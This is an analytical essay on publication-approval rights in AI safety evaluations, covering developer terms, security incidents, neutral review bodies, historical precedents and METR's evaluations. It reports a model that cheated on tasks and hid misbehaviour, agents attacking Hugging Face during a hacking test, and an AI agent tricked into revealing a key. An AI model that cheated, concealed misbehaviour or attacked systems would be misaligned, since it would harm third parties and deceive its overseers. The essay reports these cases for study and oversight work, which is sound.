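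These excerpts show what OpenAI had agreed with some testers by late 2025, but its terms may have changed since. The company took part in METR's 2026 exercise on looser terms. It also cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after its review, so it does approve some reports. These examples don't show how often it has refused or what it asked authors to change.

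### Terms in other programmes

Publication terms differ widely, even between programmes run by the same company.

- Researchers who use public models have the most freedom. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research on its API and asks people to report security problems through its disclosure programme. An older copy kept by ToS;DR, a project that tracks terms of service, describes advance notice of a publication as welcome "though not required". OpenAI applies the policy to researchers who receive free credits, which they can spend only on publicly available models. Anthropic also offers free credits and excludes non-public models.
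- In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to test forthcoming models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* encouraged them to build demonstrations of how the models could cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) banned extracting the company's technology or training other models on the outputs, and let OpenAI withdraw features without notice. The added terms contained no clause on reviewing publications, although OpenAI's general business terms applied too.
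- Experts whom OpenAI recruits to attack its models work under stricter terms. OpenAI (2023) told applicants to its Red Teaming Network that projects often involve NDAs or stay confidential indefinitely. Membership alone does not stop them from publishing their other research.
- Economists can apply for OpenAI's usage data under an NDA. OpenAI (2026) promises them independence in study design and analysis, a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant. They must share intermediate findings and send publications through an agreed review path, which checks accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The call for proposals leaves the binding terms to a later contract.
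- Anthropic limited its review rights in the usage-data pilot to user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy, and information that could help people break its usage policies. Anthropic told partners that they could publish results even if these were inconvenient for the company.
- For Google and Meta, the evidence is thinner. Both accepted METR's terms in the 2026 exercise, but one exercise doesn't establish what their usual contracts contain. Google DeepMind's own staff had written up the outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

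OpenAI's early-access terms let safety researchers use unreleased models without adding a right for the company to approve their publications. This weakens the case that testing such models requires an approval right. But those researchers had only API access, so they had fewer secrets to leak than an evaluator who sees training details.

The two usage-data programmes share most of their grounds for review. The main difference is that OpenAI also reviews for "appropriate context", which could apply to almost any finding. An economist who finds that firms hire fewer junior staff after adopting AI could say more about the jobs that AI creates. A request to add that context might improve the paper or obscure the result. The request would do little harm as an optional comment, but it would give OpenAI influence over the paper's argument if publication depended on satisfying the company. OpenAI's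 call for proposals doesn't specify whether researchers would have to comply.

Anthropic's grounds are narrower, and its privacy rules expressly treat unflattering overall findings as research results, not privacy harms. Its summary of the agreements does not specify who decides when the two sides disagree about accuracy. Anthropic also had considerable control before the researchers began. It chose three groups it already knew and trusted, and its staff reviewed the grouped answers before handing them over.

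Anthropic reports that it altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of those groups in each study, covering roughly 3% to 4% of conversations, and gave brief reasons each time. These figures exclude one question that Anthropic removed from Oxford's results because it suspected that poor wording had misled Claude. The company then published the exact data that the researchers had received, so outsiders can check the conclusions against it, but they can't check what Anthropic removed.

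All of this concerned records of how people use Claude. Testing an unreleased model would involve more secrets, so Anthropic might want broader rights. But under its own safety policy, the company has given up some control over who reviews it. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

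The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, protecting intellectual property such as training data and weights, and requiring assessors to follow confidentiality agreements. It also says assessors should show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. The Forum wants assessors to judge independently, and calls for protocols for sharing findings without exposing commercially sensitive information. It takes no position on whether a developer may approve, delay or block publication. Its members' practices differ, and its report mainly describes what they do or have considered. Developers can cite the report in support of confidentiality and careful selection of assessors, but it offers little support for a veto over findings.

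### Whether weak confidentiality would expose developers

A mandate would probably give more outsiders access, including some the developer would never have chosen. Developers can reasonably fear that any of them could lose something valuable, because criminals already target evaluators.

In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models. A researcher had put an application on the internet with a flaw that switched off its login check, and the attackers got the key by asking the AI agent running there for it. Over three weeks they used model credits worth about $600,000. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its normal work produces heavy usage and strange error messages.

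In May a second group attacked METR's public systems, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left open a route to unpublished evaluation data, including some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR believes they never discovered the flaw and took no sensitive data.

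Reading METR's drafts would not have prevented either incident. Draft review would also not have prevented the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which Hurel and colleagues use as an example of accidental exposure. Meta had distributed the model to approved researchers before the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. Anyone with a copy of the weights or a working key can misuse it without publishing a paper.

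Hurel and colleagues recommend contract terms to address these risks. Outside evaluators would have to pass a security assessment before getting access, which would expire on a set date. They would also have to report breaches, destroy data when they finish, and agree not to collect outputs to train a copy of the model. Hurel and colleagues also suggest requiring evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours, which would inform the developer quickly without letting it suppress the finding. The recommended terms do not include publication approval, even though Google supported the work and people from frontier labs took part in the workshops that informed it.

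The risk of revealing secrets to competitors is a better argument for review, because competitors do read papers. A description of how a developer prepared its training data could save a competitor months of work, and evaluators might include it to explain their method. A mandate that let evaluators publish anything they had seen would expose developers to real losses. Most of this risk would be removed if evaluators had an enforceable duty not to disclose defined secrets, the developer could check the draft for them, and there were a binding way to settle disputes before publication.

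Rivals can also use a bad result in their advertising. The developer may lose sales, but it doesn't lose a trade secret, and makers of cars and medicines face the same risk. If a paper reports that a safeguard failed in 30 of 200 tests without explaining how the developer built it, a competitor learns little that would help it build its own safeguard.

The security argument is stronger if regulators are careless about who gets access. Under voluntary access, a developer can favour an organisation like METR, which has a security certification and has since hired a security lead. A regulator might approve a university laboratory with neither. Lawmakers could address this by setting security standards for applicants and keeping the most sensitive material on the developer's own systems, as Illinois allows developers to do with auditors. A laboratory that cannot protect a model should not receive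 deep access to it, regardless of the publication terms in its agreement.

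## The case for having a neutral body decide on hazardous findings

Researchers should sometimes withhold part of a finding. If a team gets a model to write working instructions for a nerve agent, readers don't need the instructions. But the developer is a poor judge of how much else to cut. The same paragraph can endanger the public and embarrass the company, so a developer that cuts it can honestly cite the danger and still benefit from the cut. Researchers are biased too, because a striking result helps their careers. Some people therefore want a body with no stake in the result to decide. That body would rule only on hazardous findings, and the developer could still check drafts for trade secrets.

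### Details and conclusions

Authors can usually separate the dangerous details of a finding from the conclusion that damages the developer. Suppose a team asks a model for help with a difficult step in growing a virus, and experts judge its answers correct in 14 of 20 attempts. The dangerous details are the answers, the name of the virus and the prompts that got past the model's refusals. The conclusion is the score of 14 out of 20 and the judgement that a novice would get real help. A legislator or a hospital buying the model needs the conclusion, while an attacker wants the details. The developer's judgement is least reliable about the conclusion, because that is the part that loses the developer sales.

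A paper can still help attackers after the dangerous instructions have been removed. If it reports which step the model helps with most, attackers learn where to use the model, and if it names the model, they learn which one to use. If the developer can fix the problem, a short delay in publication removes most of this risk. If the weights are already public, nobody can recall the copies, and a warning might help defenders more than these details help attackers. Somebody has to make that judgement, which is harder than removing instructions.

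### What a report can say without the recipe

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It grades how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could score highly by describing a bad test well.

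Most of the criteria cover facts that would be of little use to an attacker. A report should give the number of questions, the qualifications of the people who wrote and graded them, the model version, the safeguards that were active, and human experts' scores on the same test. It should also state what score would count as strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and whether the testers chose that threshold before running the test.

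McCaslin and colleagues show how to print a sample question safely. Their invented example asks for a protocol to enhance a certain characteristic of a certain pathogen, with both names blacked out. They replace the content of the sample answer with a note that four protocol steps, about 600 words, are missing. They also report that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the test demands long, specific laboratory instructions without learning anything about how to carry them out.

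The results need even less concealment. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and reaches 68.8% in its best run. The extra correct answers in that run are mostly in the two most worrying subject areas. In a separate example, human experts average 62%. If all these figures came from one test, readers would know that the model usually did worse than experts and occasionally did better. That finding could be very damaging to a developer, even though it contains no biological information.

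Some omissions weaken a report. Readers can't judge how hard the testers tried to defeat a model's safeguards without knowing what they tried, but a full list would give attackers instructions. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out such details without losing marks if the developer gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides a statement about them for the report.

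Under this arrangement the developer still decides first what to withhold, and it may withhold proprietary methods as well as information that poses security risks. The independent party can comment on what it has seen but cannot restore anything the developer withheld. The standard therefore shows that a report can be useful without the dangerous details, but it leaves open who should settle disputes over which details are dangerous.

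### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security researchers handle a similar problem through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor privately and sets a publication date, often 90 days later, to give the vendor time to write a fix and send it to customers. The researcher publishes on that date whether or not the vendor has finished, though many researchers grant a short extension if a fix is close. The vendor cannot veto publication, and the deadline gives it a reason to hurry. The EU Code's limit of 30 business days follows the same pattern.

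A publication deadline works for a prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards, because the developer can block the prompt before then. It works less well if the same prompt defeats several companies' models, since all of them have to fix it in time. It doesn't work for a toxin recipe, which nobody can patch and which is just as dangerous after the deadline.

In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software that screens synthetic DNA orders missed them. They also found that an updated version could flag the altered sequences. The first technical report is from October 2023, and *Science* published the study two years later. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team worked with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, to place lasting limits on the data and methods through tiered access. Anyone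 can read the conclusion, but access to the hazardous material goes through controls that the screening software's vendors don't run alone.

### Government review of cryptography papers

In the late 1970s, American academics began publishing powerful new encryption schemes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed. A nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review, partly because the members, who had no security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed.

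Under the voluntary system they proposed instead, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply.

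By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the system was still running that year, that the agency had asked for only a few changes, and that there was no apparent long-term chilling effect on research.

Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged the same system a failure. Pierce wrote that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, quoting a book by the journalist James Bamford. That seems too strong, because 46 submitted papers is a large number for a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. But that count leaves out researchers who avoided the topic. Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down a federal grant for fear that the NSA would control the work.

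Wallerstein warned that the arrangement might not transfer to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, the NSA understood their work, and few papers caused a problem. AI research as a whole is very different. Mandated access might be closer, at least at first, because only approved teams would have it and a competent reviewer could read everything they wrote. No one knows how many of their papers would contain something hazardous.

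### The bird flu papers

Biology offers the closest precedent for publishing a conclusion without its details. By 2011, two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside advisers, whether the papers should be published. The board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments (NIH, 2011). Board members called the recommendation a first for the life sciences, and it did not bind the authors or the journals, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

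The journals' editors agreed to consider withholding the full details only if flu researchers and health officials who needed them had a way to get them. Four months later, the government still had not found one. AI developers may also need the exact prompt that defeated a rival's safeguards so they can test their own. Withholding a detail from the public works much better if there is a secure way to give it to the people who need it.

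In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers, heard from the authors and received a classified briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board now voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after some revision. The majority thought that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data soon.

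Eighteen experts with the same manuscript and the same briefing could not agree on whether it was dangerous. The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) concedes that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments". It lists four features that might justify changing what a paper contains, when it appears or who receives it:

- The research creates a virus strain that could do substantial harm, for example because it spreads more easily.
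- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing, limited or vulnerable.
- Misuse would take little or no further information, and only skills and materials that are easy to get.

A panel could adapt these to AI without much trouble. Suppose a prompt makes a closed model produce a correct protocol for a known toxin. If the developer can block the prompt within weeks, the panel might delay publication of the prompt until that countermeasure is in place. It would withhold the protocol for much longer, because blocking the prompt doesn't make the protocol less usable. It could allow immediate publication of the finding that the model produced a correct protocol, unless naming the model would lead attackers to it before the fix.

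The board also thought researchers should identify such problems early, not when a manuscript is ready to publish. Before an AI test begins, a panel and a research team could agree on which kinds of detail to withhold, while neither side yet knows which answer would suit the developer.

### Who could decide

A regulator that runs the access scheme would already know about each study, could demand the full draft, and could enforce its ruling against a developer. But the regulator may have cleared the model for sale, and a finding that the model helps people make weapons would then embarrass the regulator too. Its officials may also know little about virology, even if they are good at running an access scheme.

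A government security institute could test whether a detail works, and its staff can read classified material. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had assessed 30 models in two years by late 2025. Its American counterpart has relied on voluntary testing agreements with developers, so it has a reason to keep them happy. In 2025 the US government also refocused it on national security, with a remit that includes weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. A security agency might prefer to keep some weaknesses secret so that its own side can exploit them. The NSA had a similar conflict when it reviewed cryptography, because it wanted foreigners to keep using codes it could break.

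An expert panel brings the most relevant knowledge and can publish its votes and reasons, as the NSABB did. But its members will usually come from the field they judge, so academics may lean towards publication, and AI specialists may have worked for a developer or hope to. Panels can also be slow. The review of the bird flu papers lasted from autumn until the end of March, which is a long time given how quickly AI models are replaced.

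Journal editors don't depend on developers and already have expert reviewers. But they favor striking papers and seldom see intelligence about who might misuse the findings. They can also act only on papers submitted to them, and much AI research appears online without going to a journal.

None of these bodies is fully neutral, though none has the developer's direct financial interest in suppressing a bad result. Splitting the work among them would probably be better than picking one. A panel without financial ties to developers could decide, a security institute could advise it on whether a detail works, and the regulator could enforce the decision.

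### Stanford v. Sullivan

In the United States, the Constitution limits a government body's power to approve research papers. The best example is *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia about a contract for research on an artificial heart. The government offered two institutions about $1.5 million each for five years of work. The contract required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the government's contracting officer objected, the researcher could file a claim, which the same officer had another 60 days to decide. After that, the researcher could only sue.

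When Stanford University objected to the approval clause, the government withdrew the contract and gave it to St. Louis University, which apparently raised no objection. The clause therefore excluded the university that cared more about its freedom to publish.

Judge Harold Greene ruled for Stanford. The clause was a prior restraint, which lets the government stop speech before it happens, and American courts allow such restraints only in exceptional cases. The government argued that it could set conditions on work it paid for. It relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year that let the government bar staff of federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion within the funded programme. Greene found that the Stanford case differed because the clinic staff could still speak outside the programme, while the Stanford researchers could not discuss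 their results anywhere without permission. He also pointed out that the Court in *Rust* had singled out universities as a place where vague or overly broad funding conditions are unacceptable.

Greene thought the clause was plainly vague. It let the officer block unconfirmed findings if they could lead people to wrong conclusions that "might threaten public health or safety", or if publishing them might harm the agency. Greene asked who would decide that a conclusion was wrong, and whether it would be an officer with no scientific training. To be sure of complying, a careful researcher could publish only what the officer had cleared. Greene ordered the government to award Stanford the contract without the clause.

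Stanford challenged the government's power to judge the science, but not the contract's protection for proprietary information or patients' personal data.

The decision would not stop a private developer from writing an approval right into a voluntary agreement, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not companies. It could apply to mandated access if a regulator wrote or imposed the terms. The government conceded that it could not impose such a restraint on scientists it did not pay, and a regulator might pay the researchers nothing. A court could still treat access itself as a benefit that comes with conditions. The ruling also comes from a single trial court, and it relies on the special position of universities, so a non-profit tester might get less protection from it. But a panel that can withhold only listed kinds of detail, such as working synthesis steps, would be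 much easier to defend than an official who can withhold anything that "might threaten" safety.

### The fundamental research exclusion

Approval rights can cause a different legal problem for American universities. US export rules control some technology and software, and a university may need a licence to share controlled material even with foreign students in its own laboratories. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security rule *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes fundamental research results that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish without restriction.

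The rule lets a research sponsor read a draft without ending the exclusion, both to protect patent rights, if this causes only a temporary delay, and to check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor gave the researchers. The University of California warns its staff that research stops being fundamental if the sponsor will also consider whether to withhold the results. An approval right with no listed grounds, like the one in OpenAI's research publications clause, would seem to fail that test. The university would then lose the exclusion until the restriction expires or the sponsor lifts it.

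When a project loses the exclusion, the university has to check whether its results need a licence. Many don't, because they aren't on any control list, but some universities would rather turn the project down than check. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* counts a project as secret if a sponsor can delay publication for longer than is reasonably needed to look for the sponsor's confidential information, which it puts at 90 days. Stanford does not allow secret research, with limited exceptions. The University of Rochester warns that publication restrictions can be hard to negotiate away and may stop a project.

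If researchers voluntarily submit work to the US government for review before publication, BIS export rules treat it as intended for publication once they release it in line with that review. The rules have no matching provision for review by a private panel or a foreign regulator. An American university might therefore find it safer to send a hazardous finding to a US agency than to accept a developer's veto. Technology that stays restricted, such as a withheld protocol, can still come under the export rules, which is probably what most people would want.

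### Whether state review becomes censorship

Critics can point to the history of cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting alone, warned the organisers of a conference that its papers might break arms export law. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The following year George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device he had invented. The order gave no reasons, had no end date and carried a penalty of two years in prison for violating it. Officials withdrew it after public protest.

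Davida later sat on the study group that proposed voluntary review and was the only member to vote against it, partly out of fear that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. Pierce reports that the NSA did threaten to enforce stricter laws when researchers would not cooperate. In August 1982 federal departments used the threat of export sanctions to remove more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. The Justice Department had already advised in 1978 that using export rules to restrain private cryptography research was unconstitutional.

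Officials can also define danger too broadly. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that the wording of a 2026 White House policy has worried even some supporters of tighter rules, though the policy covers federal funding rather than publication. The policy moves review from the funding agencies to an independent board, so independence alone hasn't resolved those worries. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. An AI review body with a mandate to stop "dangerous" findings could similarly go from blocking weapons recipes to blocking anything that makes a model, or a government that uses it, look bad.

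Supporters of a neutral body can reply that someone will control these details in any case. If the developer does, it doesn't have to explain its decisions to the public, and researchers can't invoke the First Amendment against it. The law can require a public body to publish its reasons, and courts can overrule it, as one did in Stanford's case. The strongest safeguard is to deny the body any power over conclusions, so that it could black out a protocol but not the sentence saying that the model had produced one.

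The precedents support this reply only in part, because the reviews that worked best were advisory. Cryptographers could ignore the NSA's comments, and the bird flu researchers could have ignored the board's. The compulsory restraints fared worse. Officials withdrew Davida's secrecy order, and a judge struck down the artificial heart clause. A court barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the injunction ended after a newspaper published similar information, as the National Research Council recounts.

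A neutral body should probably have binding power only over a short list of details, which researchers accept before they get access, and an advisory role over everything else. Researchers would still need deadlines for its rulings and a way to appeal them, or the body could block a finding by never ruling on it.

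## What developer review has done to published AI evaluations

METR's descriptions of the terms of its evaluations show how developer review works in practice. METR and the developer decided what the public would read without a neutral body taking part, and the developer could have refused access altogether. Staff from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked on some of the projects.

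METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks 12 of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. The list therefore has no report on a closed model written without the developer's involvement to compare with the partnership reports.

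A list of published reports also can't show evaluations that began but never led to a report. METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens (credits for using a model), yet no xAI model appears on the list. This is probably because METR also uses such access for general research and engineering, but readers can't check this.

Developers influence METR mostly through their control over its access. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from the staff of frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it uses a lot of free tokens, and it couldn't do most of this work if developers stopped giving it access.

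### Two reports that OpenAI had to approve

METR evaluated GPT-5 around its release in August 2025, and OpenAI had to approve the public report. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato later listed what the public version left out: the exact wording and some details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some of the context around an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

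The list reveals nothing a competitor could use, and it helps readers see which parts of the report to treat with more care. The missing reasoning extracts probably matter most, because readers need the longer text to judge whether METR interpreted the short quotations fairly.

METR conducted its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

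METR explained this approval in a footnote. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential information and leave METR's conclusions about safety alone. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on information since made public. But OpenAI kept the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It had reached a similar understanding and given a similar warning for GPT-5.

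The understanding seems to have held both times. It is still weaker than a contract clause, because OpenAI can choose to ignore it and would be most tempted to when a finding was most damaging.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol contained much that a company worried about its image might object to. METR reported that the model cheated on its software tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. The cheating also prevented METR from producing an estimate it considered robust for its main measurement, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

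METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the bad behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. METR explained its reasoning and added that a future model with fewer visible faults might just be better at hiding them. Outsiders still have to take METR's word that knowing who would read the draft did not affect its balance of criticism and reassurance.

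### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has used a different arrangement, in which it writes a risk report on its own models and METR reviews it. In a pilot report from summer 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by the models that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR commented on the redactions.

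METR could therefore judge whether the missing text would change a reader's conclusions, which was impossible to tell from the public version. METR wrote at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

Anthropic also gave METR the unredacted text of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) described the redactions and found that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly. METR published one review of the 11 February version of Anthropic's report and another of the 3 March version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. This was useful because readers seldom see how an evaluator's text has changed.

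METR (2026) gave its harshest verdict in May, after examining the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. The section concerns AI systems that speed up the creation of better AI systems. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other criticisms, it thought a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

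METR judged Anthropic's conclusion unsupported, which does not mean it found the risk to be high. The criticism was still embarrassing, but Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later in the year, so publishing it evidently did not end the relationship.

Under this arrangement, if the developer writes only a summary to begin with, the reviewer has no redactions to assess and readers see no blacked-out lines showing where something is missing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But Anthropic had relied heavily on evidence that it did not publish, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

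A developer can also soften a report through word choice. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had also read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

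Anthropic's sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But 1.2 is also less than two, and most readers would react very differently to those two numbers. A statement about redactions would not have revealed the problem, because the public sentence had no visible cut. Revealing it took a reviewer who had both versions and was free to compare them in public.

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

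### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. None of the companies could veto the report. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report, telling them that it was giving notice and not asking for approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

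A company could also leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the release of any of its information. This went further than the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss, under which the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the engagement. Readers know that four companies stayed until the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left after reading its private report. Even if no company left this way, the option could have affected the report, because a company that can leave unnoticed is in a strong position when it discusses its private report with METR.

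METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not think these cuts needed a note. The assurance in its redaction summary statement that nothing else important was missing therefore depends on what METR considered highly relevant.

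METR stood by its conclusions but also said it had held back because its work depends on good relationships with companies. It had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

Any careful editor would cut a weak and marginal claim, but METR may have been less strict with weak claims that flattered a company, since its account mentions only unflattering ones. The missing comparisons seem like a bigger loss, because a regulator deciding which company to inspect first, or a customer choosing between companies, would want to know whose monitoring was worst.

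METR called these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. A month later it needed OpenAI's approval again for the GPT-5.6 Sol report, which shows that a company that accepts looser terms for one project may not offer them for the next.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

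OpenAI chose the period to investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the other, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a reasonable question, although the answer could also shift some blame away from the model.

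The agreement left out three topics from METR's earlier proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes, earlier incidents during training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR listed these exclusions prominently. Without that list, a reader could easily have taken the report for a general inquiry into what went wrong.

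METR's access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned for only two days on site. In its first private report, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, so OpenAI invited the team back. In its second, METR noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back again to work with a much larger set. The number of transcripts of agents' activity rose from about 285 to about 1,300. METR estimated that the final set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is the clearest case in METR's record of a report improving because the developer had read the drafts.

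OpenAI still controlled the evidence the team received. The team could request data but not take it directly from OpenAI's systems. It also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 in free credits for its analysis.

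OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, although it had agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw chain of thought. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 of them, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others in curly brackets.

The public therefore saw fewer than 30% of the original quotations, although the agents' reasoning was one of the investigation's seven questions. A cap on the number of quotations does relatively little damage if the evaluator can choose the most important passages. But readers have to trust the evaluator more when they get a paraphrase instead of a quotation, especially when the original is obscure. METR itself was unsure what some of the passages meant and marked those places with angle brackets.

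OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR marked where the missing context would have appeared. The agreement had already ruled out questions about how training produced the behaviour, so the scope limit and the redaction both kept information about training from readers.

OpenAI gave METR feedback that went beyond redactions, and METR responded by making corrections and editing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these edits may well have made the report fairer, but readers can't judge because they can't compare the published version with the drafts.

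METR also knew that its report might discourage other developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. It acknowledged that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. This motive is more public-spirited than keeping a client happy, but it could soften the text in the same way. The motive also persists, because an evaluator that softens one report to secure the next investigation will have the same reason to soften the next report.

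### The evidence that Anthropic removed

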